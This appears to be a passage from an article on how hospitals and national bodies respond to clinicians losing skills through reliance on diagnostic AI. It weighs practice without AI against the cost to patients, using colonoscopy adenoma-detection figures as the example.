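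Health systems have focused mainly on the tools and on general education. Banner Health scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees (Dyrda, 2026, *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*). By late October, other hospitals were introducing safeguards for physicians' skills and independent judgement (Diaz, 2026, *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*). David Cha of Premier Health in Ohio has urged physicians to learn when an algorithm might fail and when to trust their own judgement over it, and he recommends guides from the National Academy of Medicine (Becker's Hospital Review, *Ohio health system spreads AI literacy to physicians*). Physicians can learn from a general guide how AI fails, but they would need their own results to know when they are likely to do better than the AI.

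National bodies have mostly issued principles. ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, ranked the "AI diagnostic dilemma" first in its annual list of safety concerns and said that AI should not replace clinical judgement, according to AHA's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* (2026). In August, the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework of five responsibilities for physicians, including exercising clinical judgement. None of the five, as listed in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, involves measuring how good that judgement is.

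Some hospital leaders doubt that better-prepared clinicians can be the main safeguard. Patient Safety Learning (2026) reports that Sri Adusumalli, chief health information officer at Penn Medicine, said "we humans are terrible at vigilance" over algorithms and that there aren't enough people to monitor them anyway. Calibration doesn't resolve this objection, because a clinician who judges her own ability accurately can still get bored and stop checking.

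### What the measures cost

Most of these measures take up clinicians' time. Answering first can slow down every case, and reading 20 old scans a month takes time away from current patients. If a hospital turns the AI off during real care so that clinicians can practise, patients also lose whatever benefit the AI provides.

In the US Veterans Affairs study, having an AI device available raised the adenoma detection rate by about five percentage points. If an endoscopist who performs 200 colonoscopies a year did 20 of them without AI for practice, about one patient a year would leave with no adenoma found when AI would have helped to find one. Many of the extra adenomas are small, so the harm may be slight. But that patient gains nothing from the practice, and the benefit to later patients is uncertain. The hospital should at least ask patients before leaving AI out for practice.

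Clinicians can often practise working unaided without depriving any patient of AI. A radiologist can read old scans, or read today's scan alone and then look at the AI's answer before signing the report. This is harder for endoscopists, because if the AI came on only after they had searched the bowel, they would have to search it again. They could practise on recorded video, but this would test whether they recognise a polyp, not whether they steer the camera to it.

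Wachter warns against avoiding AI for fear of losing skills, because patients already suffer under a system that falls short. He says keeping that system is "not a neutral decision". Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors would presumably go further. If they are right that AI alone will give better care than physicians who use it, physicians who practise overruling the AI are preparing for a role that patients would be better off without.

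Some lost skills may not matter. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, told the same meeting as Poon that he used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, the technology had improved so much that they could deal with many of those complications without opening it. Being able to read a scan unaided still matters for as long as hospitals expect clinicians to catch the AI's mistakes, because a clinician who can't read the scan herself has little to check the AI against.
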